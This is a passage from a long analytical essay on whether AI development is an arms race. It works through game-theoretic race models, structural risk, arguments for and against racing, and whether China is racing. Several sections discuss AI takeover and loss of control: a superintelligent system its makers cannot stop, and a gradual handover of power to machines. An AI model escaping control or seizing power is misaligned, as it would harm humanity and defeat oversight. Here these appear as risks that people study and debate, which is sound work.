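Between states, the main mechanism is the security dilemma. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain why AI could make it worse. Because AI capability is so hard to measure, each government has to guess how strong its rivals are, and a nervous government will guess high. If its officials also think superintelligence might arrive suddenly and disable other countries' nuclear weapons, even a small lead looks threatening. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such an attack. Rendall and colleagues answer that an unjustified fear of attack could still make governments quick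 to fire in a crisis.

A government that takes the lead to make AI safer may provoke its rival. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and debate, agrees that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026) he warns that Beijing could see an overwhelming American lead as "a closing window", a last chance to act against Taiwan or American interests.

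Hendrycks and colleagues give a numerical example of how far fear might push a commander. The commander estimates that giving AI more control over weapons brings a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, perhaps human extinction, while holding back brings a 99 percent chance of losing a war. Weighing each outcome by its probability, he will give AI more control unless he thinks extinction is at least about ten times as bad as defeat. If his opponent makes the same calculation and the two risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe rises to 19 percent and neither side gains an edge.

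The conclusion depends heavily on the 99 percent chance of defeat. If that chance were 20 percent, the commander would gamble only if he thought extinction less than twice as bad as losing. Few commanders face near-certain defeat from declining one technology, but one who believes he does will behave as the example predicts. Race rhetoric probably has its largest effect here. Customers switch to a better model whatever anyone calls the competition, but a government that has to guess at a rival's intentions pays attention to what the rival's leaders say.

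### A model of the race

The best-known formal version of the argument predates most of today's race rhetoric. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is

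score = *c* − *s*

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Precautions therefore slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions don't matter, because only the winner's AI counts.

Each team gives its own success a value of 1 and a disaster a value of 0. It gives a rival's success a value of 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *µ* is how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When *µ* is small, the teams are so close in skill that one can overtake the others by taking slightly fewer precautions.

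In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Every team chooses

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*), or 1 if the result is greater than 1,

and the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

Suppose two teams, with *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, start at total safety. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If team A cuts its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth 1 to A, so this adds 0.01 to its expected payoff. The cut also creates a 1 percent risk of disaster in the half of cases that A would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005. A therefore makes the cut, and so does B, which leaves them level again with the same incentive to cut.

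As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable, because the winner's AI is less likely to work. At *s* = 0.5, cutting safety by another 0.01 would add 0.005 to a team's expected value and take away 0.005, so both teams stop there. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent. Each team also has a 50 percent chance of winning, so its expected value is 0.25. If both had kept to total safety, each would have had the same chance of winning and an expected value of 0.5.

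Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows all of them. With *µ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
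| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility always lowers the danger. More teams usually raise it, because a team in a field of five expects to win only a fifth of the time. It bears the risk of its own corner-cutting less often, but gains just as much from each extra chance of winning. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners, and the best of many teams is rarely weak.

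Surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks. When everyone knows everything, the leader cuts corners if the runner-up is close behind. The leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI research was close to the case of complete ignorance, since teams knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test scores with most new models, so real AI research is probably closer to the case in which everyone knows everything.

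In the model, the dangerous knowledge is about capability, and teams cannot make promises about safety or check each other's precautions. The model therefore doesn't count against Amodei's September 2026 proposal to let outsiders check a company's precautions.

### What the model takes for granted

A critic would accept the model's algebra but object to its assumptions. The teams are already racing when the model begins, none can decline to enter, and the prize goes to whoever finishes first. There is no regulator, and the formula *c* − *s* assumes that every precaution slows a team down. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggested adding a government regulator, and another thought that developers might need some safety for their systems to be effective at all.

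The assumption that a single winner will take the prize is doubtful even in exercises designed to resemble a race. In the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time.

But stating an assumption isn't naturalizing. Armstrong and colleagues say they assume the first AI will be very powerful, and they treat enmity and the number of teams as things people can change. They suggest building trust between groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects, and agreeing to take more precautions than the equilibrium would produce. They think only *µ* depends largely on the technology, and even there they propose favouring lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage. Quoting the 50 percent as a finding about the actual AI industry, without the assumptions, would be naturalizing.

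### Structural risk

In 2019 most discussions of AI risk dealt with either misuse, in which someone uses AI to do harm, or accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. They added structural risk, which arises from the incentives and environment around AI. They argued that in many situations the danger would stay much the same even if any one person behaved differently. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

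Their main example is a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking system. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

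As Zwetsloot and Dafoe say, better engineers might not have prevented the crash. But the example also supports the critics, because the pressure on the engineers came partly from their chief executive, who could have handled the unit differently. The structure that constrains one person is often a decision made by someone higher up. Chief executives are constrained in turn by investors and legislators.

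Calling a risk "structural" can hide who is responsible for it. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a LessWrong post about how to classify AI risks, the researcher Rohin Shah wrote that people do blame Boeing for "accidents", but that "structural" suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't claim this, but their term makes it easy to infer.

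They still think something can be done. Within a country, legislators and courts can change the incentives through regulation and liability. No such authority exists between countries, so states would have to agree on the problem and what limits to set, then find ways to monitor and punish violations. States have done this before, for example in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

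Dafoe, who now works on safety and governance at Google DeepMind, returned to his older argument about technological determinism in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Historians had said that technology only opens a door and people choose whether to walk through it. Dafoe replied that military and economic competition "forces us through".

His favourite case is Japan, whose rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the Japanese had largely lost the skill. This lasted about two centuries, largely because the sea kept rivals away. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and within fifteen years a new government had begun to modernise the country. Japan's refusal lasted only as long as foreign powers left it alone, and an AI company whose competitors are months behind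 has much less time than Japan had.

When the interviewer asked whether people who say "we have no choice" are avoiding responsibility, Dafoe answered that it does no good to give people who want to shape history "a naive model of what's possible". He said they should put their effort where it will last rather than where the pressure will undo it. This is good advice for campaigners, but it doesn't settle whether a particular company is resisting the pressure or adding to it.

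### Those who want to win and those who want it to stop

People who agree that the race is real disagree sharply about what to do, and some want their own side to win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage to whoever leads. He compares it to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition whose weapons were twenty or thirty years ahead defeated Iraq's army, one of the world's largest, in a hundred-hour ground war. He thinks that with superintelligence, a lead of one to three years, or possibly even a few months, might be enough.

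He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that any two governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign one would also see that falling months behind could be permanent, so each would be tempted to break the treaty first. He therefore wants the democracies to build a large lead so that they could use part of it for safety, perhaps by delaying for six months at a critical moment.

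The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports Aschenbrenner, since the leader's safety rises with its lead when all competitors know each other's positions. But safety also rises as enmity (*e*) falls, and Aschenbrenner wants to win because a Chinese victory could mean permanent dictatorship, which corresponds to a high *e*. At *e* = 1, the leader needs twice as large a lead to reach the same safety as at *e* = 0.5.

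The charge that race rhetoric is self-fulfilling applies to Aschenbrenner more than to almost anyone. He writes of what will happen "if and when" China's Communist Party wakes up to AGI, and says that America must assume a full-scale Chinese effort. So the race he urges America to win was, in June 2024, partly a forecast. Lawfare noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis, though that doesn't make the thesis wrong. Philipp Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* later compared his forecasts with events and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, which matters for his dismissal of treaties because that is also a political forecast.

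Amodei has proposed a milder strategy, in which democracies form an alliance, or "entente", to stay ahead of autocracies in AI. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, called this a "shockingly simplistic" picture of good democracies and bad autocracies. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei keeps the condition that democracies should slow down by no more than their lead over China.

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further than Amodei. Rendall and colleagues quote its call for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission recommended racing rather than claiming it was unavoidable, which implies that the government had a choice. The commission may still have been right that not racing would be worse, but it had to argue for that.

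Other writers who believe in the race want it stopped, or never properly started. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that if an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity couldn't recover, ever happens, the most likely reason will be that people failed to cooperate to end such races. Rendall and colleagues warn of being overtaken, provoking a war, and losing control of AI. They add that China doesn't yet seem set on racing to superintelligence. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente strategy is against America's security interests. Elsewhere he describes a camp within the AI safety community whose members say that superintelligence is inevitable and conclude that their own group should build it.

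The critics' charge that race talk excuses the speaker's own haste mostly doesn't apply to people who want to stop the race, because few of them are building frontier models. They are more open to the criticism that race talk weakens people's sense of responsibility. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the values of safety-minded employees "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures", which a company could easily use as an excuse. Although they want laws and international agreements, a reader who stops at that sentence might conclude that conscience is useless.

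The two groups disagree mainly about whether an agreement could detect cheating in time. If a country could go from breaking a treaty to an unbeatable lead in a few months, inspectors would have to notice within weeks, and Aschenbrenner's pessimism would be reasonable. But if the winner might lose control of its own AI, as Rendall and colleagues fear, winning alone is worth less. The race then becomes less like a prisoner's dilemma and more like an assurance game, in which a government that trusts the others has no wish to cheat. The disagreement about treaties is therefore partly about how controllable superintelligence would be.

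### Dropping the word

Both groups can reply to the critics that if everyone stopped saying "race", customers would still buy the better model, investors would still prefer the company that expected to sell more, and generals would still worry about weapons they couldn't see. The model by Armstrong and colleagues has no variable for what the teams call their contest.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks new vocabulary would be enough. But words can still matter, because some of the incentives, such as enmity, are beliefs about other people. In the two-team example where no team knows any capability, halving enmity lowers the chance of disaster from 50 percent to zero, and leaders who describe the other side as a mortal threat presumably increase enmity. In an assurance game, whether both sides race depends on what each expects of the other. Talk has much less effect on the cost of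 training a model or on how easily a customer can change supplier, so the reply is stronger coming from a company than from a government.

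## The case that competition is real but does not reward speed

Some writers accept that companies and states compete over AI but deny that racing benefits them. Customers, investors and generals will want better AI whether or not anyone calls the contest a race, but they may not reward whoever moves fastest. These writers think even a purely self-interested actor would do better to proceed carefully, at least while its rivals do. If they are right, a government that says it must race is mistaken about its own interest, which is different from making excuses. The writers start from different premises, however, some of which contradict each other.

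### When the AI may be the winner

Katja Grace has argued for this view for several years. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) observed that people who fear someone will build a machine that destroys humanity often respond by trying to build a safer machine first. She thought preventing such machines from being built at all deserved at least some consideration.

The following year, in an article for Time, she explained how AI differs from an ordinary arms race. In an ordinary one, neither country can stop building weapons, because the other would get ahead and could win. With AI, she wrote, "the winner may be advanced AI itself", in which case a country can lose by hurrying.

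Katja Grace compared the AI race to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that the ice may break if he sprints, but he would sprint more carefully than Bob, who might be about to go.

The comparison works because the sprinter would fall through the ice along with everyone else. It would work less well if Bob were already running and the ice were about to break anyway, because one more runner would then add little to the danger. Grace lists how much one more runner adds to the danger among the facts that determine what kind of game AI is. The others are how much going slower improves safety, how far one party's precautions protect everyone, whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster, and how others respond. Anyone who simply calls AI an arms race has assumed answers to all of these questions.

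In her 2026 essay, Grace uses wooden horses instead of ice as her analogy. Several cities are each trying to drag a huge horse through their gates before their enemies can get one, and nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Seeing other cities do it is a poor reason to join in. She says that people use the supposed race to justify moving fast despite great harm to others, and to justify giving up on persuading their rivals, whom they presume to be "immovably committed" by their incentives. If the rivals have merely misjudged their own interests, someone might still persuade them.

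Grace's argument that speed is a mistake "even selfishly" assumes that haste adds substantially to the risk of a disaster that would also ruin whoever hurries. That is more plausible for a country than for a founder or an investor. Grace grants in Time that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people but a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune. A founder who sees a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and a good chance of enormous wealth may serve his own interests by hurrying, however bad that is for everyone else.

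### Knowledge that leaks

In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) reach a similar conclusion without relying on the danger of AI. They argue that knowledge about AI spreads so quickly that any lead will be brief. They say the only lasting way to win a military race would be to use the lead to cripple the other country for good, by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They think officials who have this in mind should tell the public.

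Arbel and Tokson cite a series of cases in which followers caught up. In 2017 Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to take the lead. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Anthropic has reported that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, as material for distillation. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who speeds up may speed up its rivals too.

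These cases show that followers copy quickly, but they don't show that being ahead is worthless. If even a temporary lead is valuable, quick copying gives the leader more reason to hurry, so Arbel and Tokson also have to show that such a lead brings little. In the economy, they argue, AI products have few network effects (a chatbot, unlike a telephone, mostly doesn't become more useful as more people use it), and customers switch between models according to cost and convenience. They admit that there are strong arguments on both sides.

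Arbel and Tokson also address the best counterexamples, stealth aircraft and the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on computer chips. The leaders in both have stayed ahead for decades. Arbel and Tokson explain that those leads rest on factories, capital and practical know-how, which a rival can't pick up from a published paper. But frontier AI needs large numbers of advanced chips, so a lead in AI rests partly on the same things. They partly accept this, since they say policymakers may be right to seek a lasting lead in chips, data centres and electricity.

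They conclude that an American lead is "worth having", but not at the expense of ordinary regulation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, also grants that AI raises real security problems, but rejects what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that removing safety oversight will bring security through dominance.

### Taking the racers at their word

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) grant, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and act mainly to survive. They then argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous for the racer. This is an internal critique, which tries to refute a view using only what its holders already believe.

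Consider a United States that is close to a system able to neutralize China's nuclear weapons. China would have a strong reason to attack the project before its completion, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles aimed at data centres. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this:

- China might not have understood what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no reason to race against it.
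- The United States might keep its progress secret, but the electricity, chips and researchers involved would probably give it away.
- China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.

Racing against China doesn't help, whether or not China can steal the research. If it can, it keeps up, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

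If AI could give one country a decisive advantage, humans would also be more likely to lose control of it. Such an advantage almost requires a sudden leap, because gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. A sudden leap would leave the least time to work out how to control the new system, and a system that could defeat the armed forces of great powers would be very hard for its own makers to stop. Even if they kept control, the company, project leader or security officials in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, so the United States could lose its own democracy by racing to protect democracy from China.

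Katzke and Futerman conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. Holding back then has the higher expected payoff for any state that thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same. That threshold is very low only because the payoff for mutual restraint is set as high as 10.

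They also describe a case in which a state would race despite the danger. Suppose American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they regard Chinese domination as no better than human extinction, they will go ahead, because 10 percent is less than 20. But if a treaty with inspections lowered the chance of China building it to 5 percent, officials with the same values would hold back.

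The danger of an attack on data centres is the most speculative part of the argument. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop what looks like harmless activity. They add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it. They don't rule out war, since the United States risked it in the Cuban missile crisis. Their doubt doesn't affect the internal critique, because advocates of racing assume that governments understand the stakes.

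Together, the two arguments count against racing if a lead brings little, because it then isn't worth much risk, and if it brings total dominance, because pursuing it may start a war or end in disaster. But neither shows that haste would be a mistake if a lead were worth a good deal for a few years, enough to win a market or a regional war, without being sudden or threatening enough to provoke an attack. Many officials probably expect a lead of roughly this kind. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that seeking a general technological advantage over China need not include a race to superintelligence.

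### Changing the payoffs step by step

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) combines both lines of argument. They say that the case for racing rests on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it gives a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is racing or probably will. They first grant all four, and later question the claims about decisive advantage and rivals.

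They start from the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing usually have in mind, and change the payoffs as their argument proceeds. These are the payoffs for one of two states in the same position:

| Outcome for the state | Advocates' view | After counting the risks | After doubting the prize | After adding cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
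| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The risks Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list include an AI takeover, misuse by whoever controls AGI, preventive war, a chain of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Better technical methods for making AI do what its designers intend would directly remove only the first. Preventing the others depends largely on laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to change. The two also answer the claim that safety researchers need the newest systems to make progress. They point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have each generation of AI for only half as long before a more capable one replaces it.

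They doubt that a state could build the lead it would need to win the prize. A state with very advanced AI might dominate rivals that have today's systems, but not rivals one step behind it. Getting many steps ahead is hard because catching up is easier than pushing forward, and AI companies cannot at present stop a determined state from stealing their models. A state that feared being dominated could also sabotage the leader's data centres.

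In the table, counting the risks leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing alone still has the highest payoff. Doubting the prize makes racing and holding back equally good if the rival holds back, but racing is still better if the rival races, so a cautious state would race. Only the last step turns the contest into an assurance game, because it raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify this increase by saying that cooperation would reduce the risks and perhaps military tension. Their conclusion therefore depends on what cooperation can achieve, which Aschenbrenner doubts when he calls a safety treaty fanciful.

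They could have made their case stronger. To account for the risk of catastrophe, they lower the payoff when both states race, but not when only one does, although a lone racer can also lose control of its AI. They note that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, but set that possibility aside.

They don't say whether a state should race against an opponent who is certain to race, because they think no opponent is that certain. They add that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so evidence about China's aims is important. They also consider deterrence, in which each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that gets too close to superintelligence. They think this might gain time but could escalate to nuclear war. It would also become harder to enforce as better algorithms reduced the need for large data centres.

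### A model with four worlds

None of these arguments shows how bad a disaster must be before racing stops being worthwhile. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to work this out in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, which presents the KU Leuven model in which a bigger prize leaves less room for agreement. The preprint hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of the researchers work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

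In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution, which slows it down, and if it still gets to superintelligence first, nothing goes wrong. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a disaster that ruins both. Four variables determine which choice is better:

- The capability gap is how far the leading state is ahead of the other.
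- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, is how bad the disaster is on the same scale. It can be greater than 1, whereas in the model by Armstrong and colleagues a disaster is never worse than the worst kind of defeat.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ* (sigma), is how far the outcome depends on things other than capability and speed. When it is close to zero, the faster state wins for certain.

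Roussel and colleagues describe four "worlds" that the states can be in, depending on these variables. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, both race, and no other outcome is stable. In Trust, which is the assurance game, both will pause if each expects the other to. In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the one behind it races.

A simplified example shows where the line between Preemption and Trust comes from. Suppose that states A and B are equally capable, that the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), and that a state that races always beats one that pauses. A's expected payoffs are then:

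| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.5 | −0.15*C* |
| **A races** | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If both pause, A has an even chance of winning safely, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If only A races, it is certain to win, but there is a 15 percent chance of disaster. A safe victory has a payoff of 1 and a disaster has a payoff of −*C*. If both race, A wins half the time, but the 15 percent risk of disaster applies whoever wins. If only B races, A loses and still faces the same 15 percent risk.

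When B races, A should race too, however large *C* is, because the danger is the same either way and racing gives A a chance to win. When B pauses, A does better by racing only if 0.85 − 0.15*C* is more than 0.5, which means *C* must be below about 2.3. So the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *C* is below that value and an assurance game when it is above. If B pauses, racing is worth 0.70 to A when *C* = 1 but only 0.25 when *C* = 4, while pausing is worth 0.5 in both cases.

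The loss from winning to losing is set at 1, and the further loss from losing to disaster is *C*. A state above the line thinks the second loss is at least 2.3 times as large as the first. Most people who believe the disaster could be human extinction would probably agree, but a government that believes defeat means permanent subjection might not.

The example is a simplification, because it treats the outcome of the race as certain. In the full model, two equal states will both be willing to pause together when

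*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − *e*^(−0.15/*σ*)) × 0.5 − 1,

where *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. As *σ* approaches zero, the term with the exponent vanishes and the formula gives 2.33, the same as the example. With more uncertainty or a smaller prize, the formulas that Roussel and colleagues derive give lower thresholds for equal states:

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | *C* needed to pause if the rival pauses | *C* needed to pause even if the rival races |
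|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, *σ* close to 0 | 2.3 | No value is high enough |
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Uncertainty favours restraint because racing no longer guarantees victory. Pausing alone can even make sense. With *σ* = 0.1, a state that pauses while an equal rival races still wins about 18 percent of the time, and when it does, the world gets a safe system instead of a risky one.

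The thresholds depend on the 15 percent risk estimate, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey, with more than 2,700 respondents, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes, though these are informed opinions about something that has never happened. In the simplified example, a state that put the risk at 5 percent would race unless *C* were above 9, while one that put it at 30 percent would be ready to pause with others once *C* passed about 0.7.

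The model may also undervalue a joint pause, because in it two states that pause still compete, but safely, and one eventually dominates the other. A government that mainly wants to be left alone might value an agreement that kept either state from dominating at much more than 0.5. If it valued the agreement at 0.8, the threshold in the example would fall from 2.3 to about 0.3. This helps explain how Katzke and Futerman can reach an assurance game even though they treat conquest and extinction as equally bad for a state.

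### A lead that might last

The most serious objection to this position is that AI may soon do much of the work of improving AI. A small lead could then grow by itself, and speed would bring the reward racers expect. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, think the early stages of this process are arguably visible in the work AI coding agents already do for AI engineers.

Arbel and Tokson reply that a lasting lead would require exponential returns, while most technologies show diminishing ones. They also argue that hardware, factories and electricity will limit the pace, and that competitors will catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves. But a follower can stay just as close in time and still fall far behind in capability. Suppose a follower is always four months behind, as DeepSeek roughly was with R1. If some measure of capability doubles every year, the leader's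 systems will score about 1.3 times as high as the follower's. If it doubles every month, they will score 16 times as high. Four months might then be long enough for the leader to do something that its rival couldn't undo.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's better reply is that a state gains a decisive advantage only if it stays in control of its AI, and very fast improvement makes that harder. But this implies only that the advantage and the danger grow together, not which grows faster. Aschenbrenner, who thinks a few extra months of safety work at the right moment might be enough, can accept that fast improvement is dangerous and still want to be first. The disagreement is then about how hard such systems are to control, which game theory can't settle.

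### Governments that misjudge the danger

In the Roussel model, each state acts on what it believes the value of *C* to be, so a state that underrates the danger will race when it would be better off pausing. Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, President Biden's executive order on AI safety that October, the declaration 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the AI safety institutes that followed.

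However, Arbel and Tokson point out that President Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after taking office. They also quote his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth was talking about military AI in general, not superintelligence, but in the model's terms he was saying that 0.15*C* is small. Since one election can reverse the trend, it is a weak basis for predicting that rivals will come to prefer a pause.

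Rendall and colleagues give a reason to expect governments to underrate the danger. After decades without a nuclear war, states have come to behave as though deterrence will never fail, and they might draw the same false comfort from early successes in controlling AI.

A government might also have considered the danger carefully and still put *C* below the threshold. Rendall and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Taken literally, it makes *C* negative, because it ranks defeat below death. In the simplified example, a state that held this view would pause only if it put the risk of disaster above 50 percent. Katzke and Futerman quote the opposite view from Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the American atomic bomb. When asked whether the first test might set fire to the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk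 ending humanity. Neither attitude is a miscalculation, so the claim that racing is a mistake even for selfish states holds only for states that fear disaster much more than defeat.

### The state that is behind

A state that is behind has more reason to gamble than the equal states in the simplified example. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. (In the Roussel model this is a capability gap of 0.2 with *σ* = 0.1, and *W* is again 1.) By racing while the leader pauses, the state behind raises its chance of winning from 12 percent to 38 percent. It will do so unless *C* is above about 3.6. The leader has less to gain from racing and is willing to pause on its own once *C* is above about 1.4.

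Between those values, the states are in the Subversion world, where the leader pauses and its rival races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar result. A larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause but the state behind less willing, which is a problem for Amodei and others who want democracies to build a lead and then use it to work on safety.

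The leader's restraint still lowers the chance of disaster in this case, to just under 6 percent from 15 percent if both race, because the risky system is built only when the state behind wins. But the leader must accept a 38 percent chance of being overtaken, and few governments would agree to that. The state behind may also have other ways to gamble. Katzke and Futerman note that in the war games described by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the runners-up regularly turned to military force.

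A model with two states also leaves out other developers. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at AGI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects presumably had no chance of reaching the frontier. But if many actors could build a dangerous system, whether one got built would depend on the least cautious of them, and an agreement between the United States and China wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

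One remedy doesn't depend on trust. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a state that learns how to control advanced AI should give the method away, since no country gains when a rival loses control. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety methods would lower the risk whoever won. It would also make racing more attractive, because in the simplified example cutting the risk from 15 to 5 percent raises the threshold for *C* from 2.3 to 9. Two states racing at 5 percent would still be safer than two racing at 15 percent, but less safe than two that had paused.

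## Is China racing the United States to AGI?

A government that dreads the outcome of a race may still join it if it is certain that its rival is racing, so a good deal depends on whether China is in fact racing. Nobody disputes that China competes with the United States over AI, since Chinese firms sell models against American ones and Beijing has promoted the technology for years. The dispute is over whether China's government is hurrying towards AGI mainly to get there before the United States.

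### A race with one runner

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who wrote the 2018 paper on race rhetoric with Stephen Cave, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a US–China race to dominate the world began as a fiction and "in significant regards remains" one. He says that a race takes two sides that both want to win, and that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues quote him at length on this in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Rendall and colleagues also rely on his conclusion, and add that some of the Americans who tell the story probably believe it, while others may be inflating the threat on purpose.

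The clearest example of such a fiction is the Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" that Sam Altman described to US intelligence officials in 2017. About eight years later, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke reported in The Wire China that there were no signs of a major Chinese investment in such a project.

His thesis is more qualified than its title suggests. He denies that China is racing for AGI, but he thinks it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely and turn it into lasting global power. On this point he concedes more to Aschenbrenner than Arbel and Tokson do. He and Loke also call competition and rivalry between the United States and China inevitable for now.

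Ó hÉigeartaigh also observes that people within one country may disagree about what they are competing for. Some will push their government to win the race to AGI and gain a permanent lead. Others will think this is a fantasy but still want to stay ahead in an important ordinary technology, and will think that justifies at least some of the same actions. He finds the confusion dangerous, and asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held vastly different ideas of what the bombs could do. The confusion also makes his own thesis harder to test, because a government that builds data centres for its factories and one that builds them for superintelligence may look much the same from abroad for several years.

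### What Beijing has asked for

People who think China joined the race early usually start with the State Council's plan of July 2017. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in the conference slides *AGI*, quoted its opening aims to seize a "major strategic opportunity" and "to build China's first-mover advantage". The planners wanted China to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. These aims are about getting ahead of others, so China did supply some race rhetoric of its own.

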